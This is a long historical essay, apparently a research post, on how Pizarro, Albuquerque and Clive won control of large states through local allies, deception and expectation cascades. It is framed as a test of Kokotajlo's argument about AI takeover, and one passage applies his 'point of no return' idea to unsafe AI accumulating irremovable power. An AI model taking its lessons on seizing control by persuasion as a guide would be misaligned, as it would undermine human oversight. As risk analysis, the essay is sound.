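The two leaders exchanged messages as the Spaniards approached. Atahualpa sent llamas and asked when the Spaniards would arrive so that he could have food ready for them. Pizarro replied that he was only passing through on his way to another ocean, and offered to help Atahualpa in his wars. He also sent a coastal nobleman ahead to see what was happening. The nobleman came back furious, seized Atahualpa's ambassador by the ears and called him a liar. He said that Atahualpa had an army camped outside Cajamarca and had refused to see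 him. The ambassador had an innocent explanation for everything. Pizarro rebuked the nobleman in front of the ambassador, but privately decided that the nobleman was right.

Some of the Spaniards wanted to take an easier road along the coast. Pizarro argued that the local people would see this as fear and grow bolder. The mountain road climbed through a pass so steep that it had steps in places, with a stone fort at the top. A few men could have held it against an army, but Atahualpa had left it undefended.

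Atahualpa let the Spaniards through because they were very few, they had offered to fight for him, and one of his chiefs claimed to have killed three of them and a horse. When Pizarro's messenger described the Spaniards' horses and guns, Atahualpa's people answered that the horses carried no weapons and that there were only two guns. After his capture, Atahualpa told Pizarro that his own captains had encouraged him to think little of the Spaniards.

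### The ambush

The Spaniards reached Cajamarca on 15 November 1532 and found the town nearly empty. Pizarro sent two parties of about twenty horsemen to Atahualpa's camp, a few miles away, where they estimated he had more than 30,000 men. Pizarro's brother Hernando boasted that ten horsemen could deal with a chief who was refusing to obey Atahualpa. Atahualpa laughed and offered his visitors maize beer.

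According to Covey, accepting the beer would have marked the strangers as Atahualpa's subjects. The Spaniards wrote that they drank it reluctantly. Atahualpa's nephew Titu Cusi, in a later account quoted in PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, said that they poured it on the floor and angered his uncle. Either way, Atahualpa agreed to visit Pizarro the next day. Covey thinks he meant to confirm that the Spaniards now served him.

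The Spaniards were already preparing a trap. They put their artillery on a platform overlooking the town square and hid horsemen in the long buildings around it. They spent the night expecting an attack, and one of them later recalled that men had wet themselves with fear.

Atahualpa took most of the next day to arrive. He stopped outside the town, pitched his tents, and sent word that he would come in the morning. The delay might have ruined the plan, because the Spaniards could not stay hidden and ready indefinitely. In Hernando Pizarro's account, which History Weblog's *Pizarro ambushes Incan emperor* (2012) reproduces, Francisco Pizarro begged him to come at once because supper was waiting. Atahualpa agreed and left his armed men behind.

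Atahualpa entered the square near sunset on a litter, while attendants swept the road before him and sang. In *Capture of an Inca King*, Pizarro's secretary Xeres claimed that the attendants had hidden slings and stones under their clothes. This claim made the attack look like self-defence. Covey agrees that some of them carried slings, but says that the experienced soldiers were not there.

A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came out with an interpreter and a religious book. Atahualpa threw the book to the ground and demanded that the Spaniards return what they had looted on their march. Valverde went back to Pizarro, who gave the signal. The guns fired and the horsemen charged. The fleeing crowd broke down part of the wall around the square. Pizarro fought his way to the litter and seized Atahualpa by the arm, while his men cut down the nobles carrying it.

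The attack lasted about half an hour. Xeres wrote that no Inca raised a weapon against a Spaniard, and the only Spanish injury he mentioned was a slight wound to Pizarro's hand. The Spaniards estimated that they had killed 2,000 people, while the publisher's summary of Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* refers to hundreds. Kokotajlo attributes the deaths to a volley of gunfire, but in Xeres's account, horsemen and men on foot with swords did most of the killing. Covey objects to Jared Diamond calling the event a battle in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, because it was the betrayal of a diplomatic meeting.

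### Eight months behind a hostage

Pizarro's men were following a familiar European practice of capturing a great lord and ransoming him, Covey explains, and did not think they had conquered an empire that evening. Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525 and the pope in 1527, and both had gone free after making payments and political concessions. Pizarro also had the recent example of Cortés capturing Moctezuma.

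Atahualpa offered to fill a room 22 feet by 17 with gold, to a line about halfway up the wall, and to fill it twice over with silver, all within two months. The Spaniards let him keep his court and servants, and lords came from all over the country to kiss his hands and feet. When Pizarro accused him of gathering troops, Atahualpa answered that nobody in the land would move without his permission, so if an army came, Pizarro could punish him.

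These orders protected the Spaniards even far from Cajamarca. In January 1533 Hernando Pizarro set out with twenty horsemen and a few gunners on a journey of more than three months. Village after village fed his men and supplied porters. He went as far as the great temple of Pachacamac on the coast, where he smashed the idol in public. Three other Spaniards went to Cuzco under the protection of one of Atahualpa's brothers. Hernando even met Challcuchima, one of the generals who had defeated Huáscar, whom the Spaniards believed to have 55,000 soldiers. He told Challcuchima that Atahualpa was a prisoner and that Francisco Pizarro was angry at how long the gold was taking. This persuaded the general to return with him to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards soon imprisoned him too.

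The delay also let Pizarro's force grow. His partner, Diego de Almagro, arrived in a group of ships that brought 150 Spaniards and 84 horses, and he reached Cajamarca in April. By then, the Inca armies had lost their best chance to overwhelm Pizarro's original 168 men.

After reading a long history of the conquest, Kokotajlo counted three serious Inca mistakes. They let Pizarro through their defences, Atahualpa walked into the ambush without an armed guard, and his subjects obeyed him after his capture, although the Spaniards were plainly untrustworthy and playing for time. The first two look like the overconfidence of a ruler who had just won a civil war. The third is easier to defend, because an attack would probably have got Atahualpa killed, and ransom was a plausible way out, since it had worked for a king and a pope. His generals also owed their positions to him, and the civil war had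 left them surrounded by people who wanted revenge.

During these months, Atahualpa's men killed Huáscar while bringing him north as a prisoner, though Atahualpa claimed they had acted without his knowledge. The death removed a rival whom Pizarro might have made emperor in Atahualpa's place, but it also meant that the Spaniards could help choose the next ruler if Pizarro killed Atahualpa too.

The Spaniards killed Atahualpa in July 1533, after most of the treasure had arrived. A local lord had reported that Atahualpa had secretly summoned an army from Quito. Pizarro and his officers sentenced him to burn, but had him strangled instead because he agreed to be baptized. Xeres presented the plot as real, but Covey finds little evidence for it and calls the trial hasty. He thinks the Spaniards wanted to crown a prince whom the Inca nobility would accept. Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco saw Atahualpa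 as a usurper whose generals had just taken their city. Keeping him alive helped the Spaniards collect gold in the north, but made it harder to form an alliance with the south.

### Allies on the road to Cuzco

Pizarro immediately helped to crown Tupa Wallpa, another member of the royal family, and in August 1533 they set out together for Cuzco. Spanish eyewitnesses described an advance by a few hundred of their countrymen, but Mikecz estimates that 300 to 500 Spaniards travelled with more than 10,000 other people, including Inca soldiers, noblewomen, provincial militias, Africans, Central Americans and porters. Nobody counted them at the time, and part of his estimate rests on the treasure, which weighed at least 17,000 kilograms and would alone have needed a thousand porters.

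The Spaniards lost only five or six of their own men on the whole journey, all in one fight near Cuzco. Inca scouts went hundreds of kilometres ahead of them. The Huanca of the central highlands told Spanish officials between 1558 and 1561 that they had supplied food and several thousand porters. They had reason at the time to stress their past services, so the figures may be too high. Historians also dispute whether the Huanca had made a formal alliance, since the feasts that the Spaniards took as a welcome may have had local purposes.

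Even before the Spanish invaded, the Cañari and Chachapoya had reasons to fight Atahualpa's armies and to resent Inca rule in general. Both peoples supported Pizarro, and *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) collects early testimony about that support.

Tupa Wallpa died on the way to Cuzco, and the Spaniards needed another prince. Manco Inca, a son of Huayna Capac, joined them and escorted them into the city in November. He then helped them drive the rest of Atahualpa's forces back towards Quito. The alliance benefited Huáscar's faction, because a few hundred foreigners had helped it reverse its defeat in the civil war. *An Ethno-Spatial History of Conquest* (Mikecz, 2016) argues that asking how so few conquered so many is the wrong question, because the Spaniards had joined a war that Andeans were already fighting.

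### Manco turns on the Spaniards

The Spaniards ruled through Manco for more than two years. In 1536 he escaped from their control and raised an army to expel them.

Manco's forces besieged Cuzco from May 1536 until March 1537. HistoryNet counts 196 Spaniards in the city, with about 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies, while Mikecz writes of thousands of native allies. Manco's soldiers had learned how to fight horsemen. They barricaded and flooded the streets, dug holes in them, and bombarded the city with slingstones and burning arrows.

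The besiegers' most useful position was Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above the city. According to the encyclopaedia article *Siege of Cusco*, fifty horsemen and Andean auxiliaries broke out and pretended to flee towards Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. They then turned back and attacked the fortress from outside. A stone fatally wounded their commander, Juan Pizarro, another of the brothers, but the attackers took the outer walls with scaling ladders and eventually captured the whole fortress. Its capture eased the pressure on the city but did not end the siege.

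Meanwhile Francisco Pizarro sent relief columns from Lima. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed four in succession, and the commander of a fifth turned back. By the count in Weapons and Warfare, the first three together had over 160 men, about as many as had captured Atahualpa. Quizo then besieged Lima. Mikecz thinks the Spanish colony came close to collapse.

In 1536 columns of Spaniards died in the central Andes, which Pizarro had travelled through safely in 1533. The historian John Hemming argued that the steep terrain cancelled out the advantages of horses and steel. Mikecz objects that some of the destroyed columns had used the same roads as Pizarro. In 1533 people along the route had fed the Spaniards, carried their baggage and told them what lay ahead. By 1536 many of these people had changed sides, and the Spaniards had lost their help and information.

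The comparison supports Mikecz, although other things had changed besides the alliances. The Incas now had three years' experience of fighting Spaniards, and Manco could attack without risking the life of a captive ruler. But similarly armed Spaniards did far worse when they lost local help, which is hard to explain if weapons alone had been enough in 1533.

Local help also saved the Spaniards who survived. Manco's brother Pawllu and an Inca general named Pascac sided with them and helped force Manco's retreat. In January 1537 Hernando Pizarro attacked Manco's base at Ollantaytambo with 100 Spaniards and some 30,000 Andean auxiliaries, but Manco beat them off.

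### The conquerors fight each other

Almagro had gone to Chile hoping to find another Peru, and did not find one. His return in the spring of 1537 freed Cuzco's garrison from the siege, but he had come to take the city for himself. The king had granted him the lands beyond the southern boundary of Pizarro's province, and nobody knew exactly where that boundary ran. In *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, Pedro Pizarro, a cousin and companion of the Pizarro brothers, blamed newly arrived soldiers for encouraging Almagro to claim Cuzco.

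Diego de Almagro seized Cuzco and imprisoned two of Francisco Pizarro's brothers. The Pizarros defeated and executed him in 1538. In 1541 supporters of Almagro's son murdered Francisco, and a royal army defeated the son the next year. Francisco's brother Gonzalo then led a rebellion against the crown, which ended with his execution in 1548.

Andean leaders took part in these quarrels, and their followers fought on both sides. Pawllu kept considerable power throughout these years by working within the Spanish system. The Incas were as divided as the Spaniards. Manco was the leader best placed to profit from a Spanish civil war, but his brother Pawllu was helping the Spaniards against him.

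Manco had withdrawn to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains north-west of Cuzco. Mikecz writes that Manco still commanded more than 20,000 troops, who raided the Spaniards and their Andean allies. Spanish fugitives he had sheltered murdered him in the mid-1540s. His sons continued to rule Vilcabamba and negotiated with the Spanish authorities for years, sometimes on quite favourable terms. In 1572 the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent an army that captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru, and Toledo had him executed in Cuzco.

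### Was it a conquest?

The Spaniards captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in half an hour, but they took forty years to gain control of the country. Popular accounts often merge the two. After the ambush, Pizarro could give orders through Atahualpa to people who already obeyed him, which brought Pizarro gold, safe roads and time. But he had no lasting authority of his own, and he needed a new prince to rule through as soon as Atahualpa died. The Spaniards gained real control later, through alliances, reinforcements, several wars and the gradual replacement of Inca officials with Spanish ones.

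In an online discussion with Kokotajlo, a critic argued that "conquest" was the wrong word for what Cortés and Pizarro had done. The two men had brought down recent and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, the critic said, but they had far less control than Nazi Germany had over occupied Poland or France. Most people in the Americas remained outside effective Spanish rule for much longer. The critic thought that calling Cortés and Pizarro conquerors meant accepting their own propaganda and reading later events back into the 1500s.

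Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander the Great had not conquered Persia either. He proposed instead that people have been conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. He had AI in mind, and argued that it would be too late to respond once unsafe systems had so much political, social and military power that nobody could remove them, even if life still looked normal. He believed that events in the Americas had moved too fast for the inhabitants to study their enemies, copy their technology and unite, though he added that he did not yet know much about the history.

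His test suits the question of AI takeover, but it gives a later date for Peru than the famous ambush at Cajamarca suggests. Manco had a realistic chance of victory in 1536, four years after the ambush, and his army had by then learned a great deal about fighting Spaniards, but the Incas never managed to unite. They may have lost their chance in 1537, when Manco missed his best opportunity to retake Cuzco, or some years later, as more settlers arrived. Even a victory might only have brought a larger Spanish expedition.

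The defenders therefore lost their chance of winning decades before Spain governed the whole country, so the slow spread of Spanish control, which the critic points to, did not help them. They also could not easily see how little time they had. In 1533 and 1534, when the Spaniards were still few, Manco was using them to defeat his brother's generals.

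## Did the same methods work in Asia, against opponents with similar weapons?

In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards had two advantages that Europeans lacked in Asia. Old World diseases spread among people with no immunity, and the Spaniards' opponents had no guns or horses. Around the Indian Ocean, people had lived with smallpox for centuries, and rulers had cavalry and bought or made cannon. The Asian cases therefore show how far a small force could get through local rivalries, allies and deception when it brought no new epidemic and its weapons were familiar.

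Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports for the king of Portugal between 1507 and 1515, and Robert Clive won control of Bengal for the English East India Company between 1756 and 1765. Of the two, Kokotajlo used only Albuquerque's campaign. He pointed out that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, that his enemies had more cannon in several battles, and that neither plague nor civil war helped him.

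### Ships, winds and a list of ports

Indian Ocean winds blow from the south-west for about half the year and from the north-east for the rest. Merchants sailed with the wind, waited in port for it to turn, and passed through a few narrow straits. King Manuel I of Portugal ordered Albuquerque to take three places on these routes: Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Aden near the entrance to the Red Sea, and Malacca on the strait between India and China. Whoever held all three could tax or block much of Asia's sea trade without ruling any large country.

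The plan depended on ships. By the early sixteenth century, European shipbuilders had found ways to mount heavy guns on large sailing vessels. A Portuguese fleet could bombard a waterfront, land soldiers and take them off again if the attack failed, and an inland army could not follow them to sea. But the advantage had limits. On the way to Malacca, Albuquerque's fleet met a Javanese junk bigger than his flagship. Cannonballs bounced off its hull, and its crew surrendered only after two days of bombardment.

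Albuquerque first attacked Hormuz in 1507, with about 500 men. He defeated the ships in the harbour, made the king pay tribute and began to build a fort, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave. He came back in 1515 with about 1,500 Portuguese and 700 soldiers from Malabar, on the south-west coast of India. By then a powerful minister controlled the young king. Albuquerque's men killed the minister at a meeting, much as Pizarro had turned a meeting into an ambush, but here the king benefited. He kept his throne under Portuguese protection and let Albuquerque have his fort.

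Albuquerque also relied on an alliance the Portuguese had made before he took command. The king of Cochin, on the Malabar coast, supplied most of the pepper they shipped home each year, and gave them a safe harbour and some soldiers. In return, they protected him from his enemies. His pepper paid for their voyages, so they could not simply dictate to him. When a cousin challenged the king in 1510, Albuquerque delayed an attack on Goa to drive the cousin into exile.

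### Goa: taken, lost and taken again

In February 1510 Albuquerque was sailing for the Red Sea with 23 ships, 1,600 Portuguese soldiers and sailors, 220 auxiliaries from Cochin and 3,000 slaves who served as fighters. On the way he met Timoji, a powerful privateer who already had dealings with the Portuguese. Timoji offered 2,000 men to help take Goa, which was not on the king's list. He said that the sultanate of Bijapur, which ruled the city, was preparing a fleet there to use against the Portuguese. The old sultan had just died, his heir Ismail Adil Shah was young, and many of Goa's Hindus resented Bijapur's Muslim rulers.

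After his troops captured an outlying fort, Albuquerque promised Goa's leading men religious freedom and lower taxes. They accepted, and he occupied the city on 17 February without resistance. He found half-built ships there, as Timoji had said he would. He made Timoji chief tax collector for the Hindus and let the Muslims live under their own law and magistrate.

Albuquerque lost Goa within four months, partly because his political information was out of date. He hoped for an alliance with Vijayanagara, a Hindu empire that was often at war with Bijapur. But Bijapur's ruler, Ismail, had just made a truce with Vijayanagara, which freed him to send 40,000 men against Goa. They attacked during the monsoon rains in May, when disease had killed many of the Portuguese and their food was rotting. Muslims on the outskirts rose in support. Albuquerque had Timoji's men kill the Muslims in the citadel,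 and on 31 May he fled to his ships with about 500 Portuguese. Storms then kept the fleet in the river mouth until August, under fire from the shore, while the crews ate rats and leather.

By the autumn, Timoji was reporting that Ismail had gone to fight Vijayanagara and that people in Goa had risen against the garrison. Albuquerque had talked a captain bound for Malacca into joining him, and more ships had arrived from Portugal. He now had about 1,700 men against a garrison of 8,000 to 10,000. On 25 November his men stormed the city in about five hours, losing 50 dead and 300 wounded. Albuquerque then ordered the killing of the Muslims who had not escaped.

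Indigenous allies made up nearly all of the army that took Tenochtitlan, but at Goa the Portuguese did most of the fighting. Timoji had promised 4,000 men and 60 light galleys for the second attack, but he arrived after the assault. He helped most by telling Albuquerque when the city was weak. Other local people joined in once the Portuguese were winning. Albuquerque wrote to his king that notables who had lost their lands to Bijapur came down from the hills, blocked the roads and killed everyone who tried to escape.

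### Malacca fell, but Aden did not

Malacca's merchants came from all over Asia, and their interests conflicted. When a Portuguese captain arrived in 1509 with orders to trade peacefully, Gujarati and Javanese merchants saw him as a threat and persuaded Sultan Mahmud Shah to attack the Portuguese ships. The captain escaped but left about twenty men behind. Nina Chatu, a rich Hindu merchant, helped one of them, Rui de Araújo, send Albuquerque reports on the sultan's army.

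Albuquerque sailed for Malacca in April 1511. In his letters he counted 700 Portuguese and 300 Malabari soldiers, while Giovanni da Empoli, an Italian merchant, gave figures of 1,500 and 800. The winds prevented a return to India that season, so a defeat would have been a disaster. The sultan had about 20,000 men and thousands of firearms and small cannon. But Albuquerque thought only 4,000 were fit for battle, and Araújo wrote that the city was short of gunners and gunpowder, so the sultan's forces could not use their weapons as well as the Portuguese could use similar ones.

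Before the attack, Hindu merchants offered Albuquerque their support, as did five Chinese captains who were angry at the sultan's treatment of them. He asked the Chinese only for barges to land his troops, and told them they could leave the harbour so that they would not suffer if he lost. His men captured the bridge at the centre of the city on 25 July, but ran short of supplies and withdrew. In August they took the bridge again and held it while the ships bombarded the city for ten days. Merchants from Pegu, in present-day Myanmar, made a separate peace, and Albuquerque gave them flags to mark their houses. The sultan fled inland. Albuquerque let his men loot the city but forbade them to touch the property of the Hindus, Chinese and Peguans.

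Albuquerque lost only 28 men at Malacca. He did not need the merchants to fight for him, but their help and neutrality left the sultan with fewer defenders and no secrecy.

In 1513, Albuquerque attacked Aden with roughly 1,000 Portuguese and 400 Malabari soldiers, but no local partner like Timoji or Nina Chatu. His men tried to climb the walls, their ladders broke under the weight, and he gave up the assault the same day. Kokotajlo is wrong to write that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and he never took Aden, so merchants could still carry spices to Egypt through the Red Sea.

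The Portuguese did not conquer Bijapur, Vijayanagara or any other great inland state either. Any military advantage they had in western India did not let them control large territories, according to Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, a book on Portugal's wars. Their ships' guns could protect a port, but they had only a few thousand men, too few to garrison a country. Their experience at Goa had shown how vulnerable they might be when an inland ruler was free to concentrate on them. More ambitious Portuguese and Spanish ventures in China, Ceylon and Cambodia ended in defeat.

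### A nawab at odds with his bankers and generals

Almost 250 years after Malacca fell, the East India Company won control of Bengal, a large and rich inland state. Bengal was nominally a Mughal province, but its governors, the nawabs, had ruled independently since the 1740s. The Company, an English trading corporation, had a fort at Calcutta and did business under privileges that a Mughal emperor had granted in 1717.

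Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab in April 1756, at 23. He ordered the British and the French to stop strengthening their forts. The British refused, and in June he took Calcutta with nearly 50,000 men. Many of his British prisoners died overnight in a small cell that became notorious as the Black Hole. The Company's council in Madras sent a naval squadron and Clive, with 900 European soldiers and 1,500 sepoys, Indian soldiers in the Company's service. The council wanted the expedition to regain its privileges, obtain compensation for its losses, and support any discontent or ambition among the nawab's subjects.

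Clive recaptured Calcutta in January 1757. A month later, he attacked the camp of the nawab, Siraj, in thick fog. The attack went badly and Clive lost 57 men, but it frightened Siraj into restoring the Company's privileges. Clive next took the French post at Chandannagar. The governor of nearby Hooghly could have sent help but had accepted a bribe to stay out of the fight. Clive then ignored his orders to return to Madras.

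Siraj was losing allies. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, feared for their wealth and had hired a general, Yar Lutuf Khan, to defend them. Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the army, and another general, Rai Durlabh, also wanted to remove Siraj as nawab. Siraj had sent many of his best troops to guard against an Afghan army that had just sacked Delhi.

In *The Battle of Plassey, 1757*, a letter about the campaign, Clive wrote that some of the nawab's principal officers approached the British about deposing him. Clive had reason to present the plot as theirs, and Company officials in Madras had encouraged him to look for one, but the conspirators plainly had motives of their own. The historian William Dalrymple writes that the Jagat Seths, a Bengal banking family, offered the Company more than £4 million, plus 110,000 rupees a month to pay its troops. If so, they were trying to hire a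 foreign army to overthrow the nawab.

### The secret treaty and the false one

On 1 May the Company's committee in Calcutta voted to support Mir Jafar. Under a secret treaty, the British would help make him nawab, and he would pay the Company, its forces and the committee members very large sums.

Omichund, a merchant with access to Siraj's court, knew about the plot and threatened to reveal it unless he received three million rupees. Clive proposed drawing up a real treaty on white paper, which did not mention Omichund, and a false one on red paper, which promised him the money. Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the squadron, signed only the real treaty, so someone forged his signature on the other. Omichund believed the red treaty and kept quiet, then learned after the victory that he would get nothing. Clive told Parliament in 1773 that the trick had been justified because Omichund's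 threat had put the lives of Englishmen at the nawab's court at risk.

The forgery protected the conspiracy for a few weeks, but Mir Jafar and the bankers joined because the Company offered something they wanted, and they knew the terms. They were probably less aware of how hard it would be to remove the Company afterwards.

### How many men fought at Plassey?

Clive marched on 13 June with, in his own round figures, 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys and eight guns. He did not know whether Mir Jafar would keep his side of the bargain. Siraj suspected the plot and had made Mir Jafar promise not to join the British in battle, but Mir Jafar sent Clive messages saying that he would still honour the treaty. On 21 June Clive and nineteen other officers voted on whether to attack at once or wait for help from another Indian power. Clive was among the thirteen who voted to wait, but about an hour later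 he changed his mind and ordered the advance.

The armies met on 23 June near the village of Plassey. Clive estimated that the nawab had 15,000 horsemen, 35,000 foot soldiers and more than forty cannon, which meant the nawab's men outnumbered his by nearly seventeen to one. But only about 12,000 of them, under the loyal commanders Mir Madan and Mohanlal, took a serious part in the battle, along with some 50 French gunners. The other 38,000 or so stood in a wide arc under Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and Yar Lutuf Khan and hardly moved, so the odds against Clive were closer to four to one.

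For several hours the two sides exchanged cannon fire, while most of the British force sheltered in a mango grove. Then a rainstorm soaked the nawab's gunpowder, but the British had covered theirs with tarpaulins. Mir Madan charged, assuming the British guns were useless too, and was mortally wounded. Siraj begged Mir Jafar to defend him. Mir Jafar promised to, then sent Clive a message urging him to attack. Rai Durlabh advised Siraj to pull back the army and go home, and Siraj fled on a camel with 2,000 horsemen.

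The British advanced and captured the camp by five in the afternoon. Clive reported 22 of his men dead and 50 wounded, and about 500 enemy dead. His men had fired on Mir Jafar's division because they did not recognise it. The conspirators had done little to coordinate with Clive, but he needed only their inaction and their bad advice to the nawab.

### From a friendly nawab to the taxes of Bengal

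Clive made Mir Jafar nawab six days after the battle, and Mir Jafar's son had Siraj murdered. Mir Jafar owed the Company and its officers 22 million rupees, and he granted the Company land around Calcutta and between the city and the sea.

The Company received the right to collect Bengal's taxes, known as the diwani, eight years after Plassey and after another war, though popular accounts often say it came with Plassey itself. Mir Jafar soon resented his dependence on the British and encouraged the Dutch to send troops from Java, but Clive defeated them in November 1759. In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim proved no more obedient, and in 1763 the Company went to war with him and restored Mir Jafar.

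Mir Qasim then allied with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and the nawab of neighbouring Awadh. At Buxar, in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, defeated the alliance's some 40,000 men. The Company lost 289 dead, thirteen times as many as Clive had reported at Plassey. Before the battle, the alliance had a realistic chance of driving the British out, so Bengal's rulers lost control for good at Buxar rather than at Plassey.

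The emperor granted the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa by an order dated 12 August 1765. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?*, an article on the grant, notes that he controlled none of these provinces at the time. Many people confuse the order with the Treaty of Allahabad, which the Company signed with Awadh four days later. eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text* reproduces the treaty's eleven articles, and none grants the diwani. The treaty required Awadh to pay five million rupees and let the Company trade duty-free, but it left the nawab in power.

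The diwani let the Company pay its soldiers out of Indian taxes. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India, which helped it fight wars it could not otherwise have afforded.

### Sharman: deference more than dominance

The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which many historians have used to explain European expansion. It holds that constant war in Europe produced better weapons, tactics and states, which then allowed Europeans to conquer other continents. Sharman writes in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that expansion "was as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination".

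Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of the military revolution. Europeans sent small expeditions and private companies to Asia rather than their great armies, and these had to cultivate local allies, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of his book *Empires of the Weak*. Sharman thinks Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. His alternative explanation, according to a summary of the book in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' catalogue, is that they deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa, benefited from disease in the Americas, and dominated the sea largely because most land powers cared little about it.

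Albuquerque's record mostly supports Sharman. The Portuguese needed the goodwill of Cochin, failed at Aden, and held Goa while Bijapur was busy elsewhere. Malacca fits less well, because Albuquerque destroyed the government of an important trading state that had plenty of guns. But Malacca depended on sea trade and imported its rice, so it was unusually exposed to a hostile fleet. Not every Asian power neglected the sea, either. The Mamluk rulers of Egypt sent one fleet to India against the Portuguese and were building another in 1510.

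Bengal is harder for Sharman to explain. Until 1756 the Company behaved much as he describes, trading by permission and complaining when nawabs restricted it. Within nine years it had defeated two nawabs and an emperor, before the Industrial Revolution could have given it much advantage. Sharman can reply that it won with the help of Indian soldiers, bankers and conspirators, which is how he thinks Europeans usually succeeded. Clive also received the diwani at the emperor's court, as though he were a Mughal official. But by then the deference was a formality, because the Company had beaten the emperor in battle the year before.

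Sharman also objects to linking Cortés, Vasco da Gama and Plassey into "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance" (quoted in the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*). His warning applies to Kokotajlo's argument too, because a few victories spread over centuries do not show that small forces could usually take over large states. However, Kokotajlo needs only one sound case to make his argument.

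### The better precedent for persuasion

Bengal is a better precedent for takeover by persuasion than Albuquerque's ports. Albuquerque used local information well and kept some groups neutral, but he took Goa and Malacca by assault and never ruled a large country. The East India Company took over a functioning state, including its tax system. It won at Plassey mainly because the nawab's commanders kept about three-quarters of his army out of the fight. No epidemic had weakened Bengal, and the nawab had more guns than Clive did.

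The Company had more than persuasion to rely on, however. It had traded in Bengal for decades, had an agent at court who could report on the nawab's enemies, and could offer the conspirators a disciplined army that had already beaten Siraj's forces at Calcutta. Without these advantages, the conspirators would have had little reason to deal with Clive. Persuasion did not keep Mir Jafar or Mir Qasim obedient once they were in power, and the Company kept Bengal because it could defeat them and the allies they found.

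## How does a small force come to command a large one?

Most of the soldiers Cortés, Pizarro and Clive eventually led were not European. The three men gained command of them in broadly similar ways. A newcomer finds a region where people already want to fight each other and makes himself useful to one side, as Cortés did to the Tlaxcalans. His first successes attract others, who join because they expect still more to join. He gains control of the rival state's leadership by seizing the ruler, as Pizarro did, or by striking a deal with the ruler's generals, as Clive did. After winning, he keeps the old taxes and officials and puts himself in charge of them.

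Niccolò Machiavelli described part of this pattern in *The Prince*, written around 1513, before Cortés sailed. He observed that when a powerful foreigner enters a country, the subject states rally to him out of hatred for their ruler. He advised the foreigner to protect his weaker neighbours without letting them grow strong, to humble the strongest, and to keep other foreign powers out. But Machiavelli wrote as if all the subject states joined quickly and with little effort from the foreigner. In Mexico, some cities joined Cortés early, some joined after fighting him, and others waited until Tenochtitlan was starving.

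### Obedience and expectation

In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo called takeover a diplomatic process. He meant that a conqueror gets people to obey by defeating rivals in battle and by offering a better Schelling point than the other claimants to the throne. A Schelling point is a leader or option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two people who agreed to meet in a city but forgot to name a place might both go to the main railway station, each expecting the other to go there.

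Obedience can depend on what people expect others to do. A soldier who refuses an order alone will probably be punished, but if the whole army refuses, the ruler can do little. A claimant to power therefore gains a great deal when people believe that others will follow him. He can create that belief by winning a victory or by bluffing.

Calling this process "diplomatic" understates how violent it was. Cortés persuaded the Tlaxcalans partly by burning their villages. Persuasion in Kokotajlo's sense means changing what people expect to happen if they join or refuse, and a conqueror can do that with promises, lies or terror.

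### Ten cities and a hegemon

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how such decisions build on each other. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. He adapted the idea from Schelling's work on why neighbourhoods become segregated.

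Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

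In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and let *r* be the share that has already joined. One step later, the share that has joined will be *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*, because nobody else's threshold has been reached.

The same reasoning applies to a war of conquest. In an invented example where the larger side wins, a hegemon (a state that dominates its neighbours) has 60,000 warriors, and its ten subject cities have 10,000 each. The first city will join a revolt once the rebels' strength reaches 5,000, the second at 15,000, the third at 25,000, and so on up to 95,000 for the tenth.

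Now some newcomers arrive whose fighting strength is worth 5,000 warriors. That is just enough for the first city to join, which brings the coalition to 15,000. The second city then brings it to 25,000, and so on until all ten have joined and the total is 105,000. The newcomers supply less than five per cent of that strength. Without them no coalition forms, even though the ten cities could have beaten the hegemon at any time by acting together.

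| Version of the example | Coalition's final strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers worth 5,000 | 105,000 | Coalition wins |
| No newcomers | 0 | No revolt |
| Third city waits for 30,000 instead of 25,000 | 25,000 | Coalition loses |
| Third city waits for 30,000, newcomers worth 10,000 | 110,000 | Coalition wins |
| Original thresholds, newcomers worth 14,000 | 114,000 | Coalition wins |

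A small addition can therefore be decisive, but only if the grievances are distributed in the right way. When the third city waits for 30,000, the average threshold rises by only one per cent, from 50,000 to 50,500, yet the revolt collapses. The seven cities after it never join, though they might hate the hegemon as much as before.

The result also holds when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. At most about six people rioted until the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. He concluded that inferring what people want from what a group ends up doing is risky. By the same reasoning, the size of Cortés's final coalition does not prove that hatred of the Mexica was unusually strong, and a failed revolt elsewhere would not prove that people were content.

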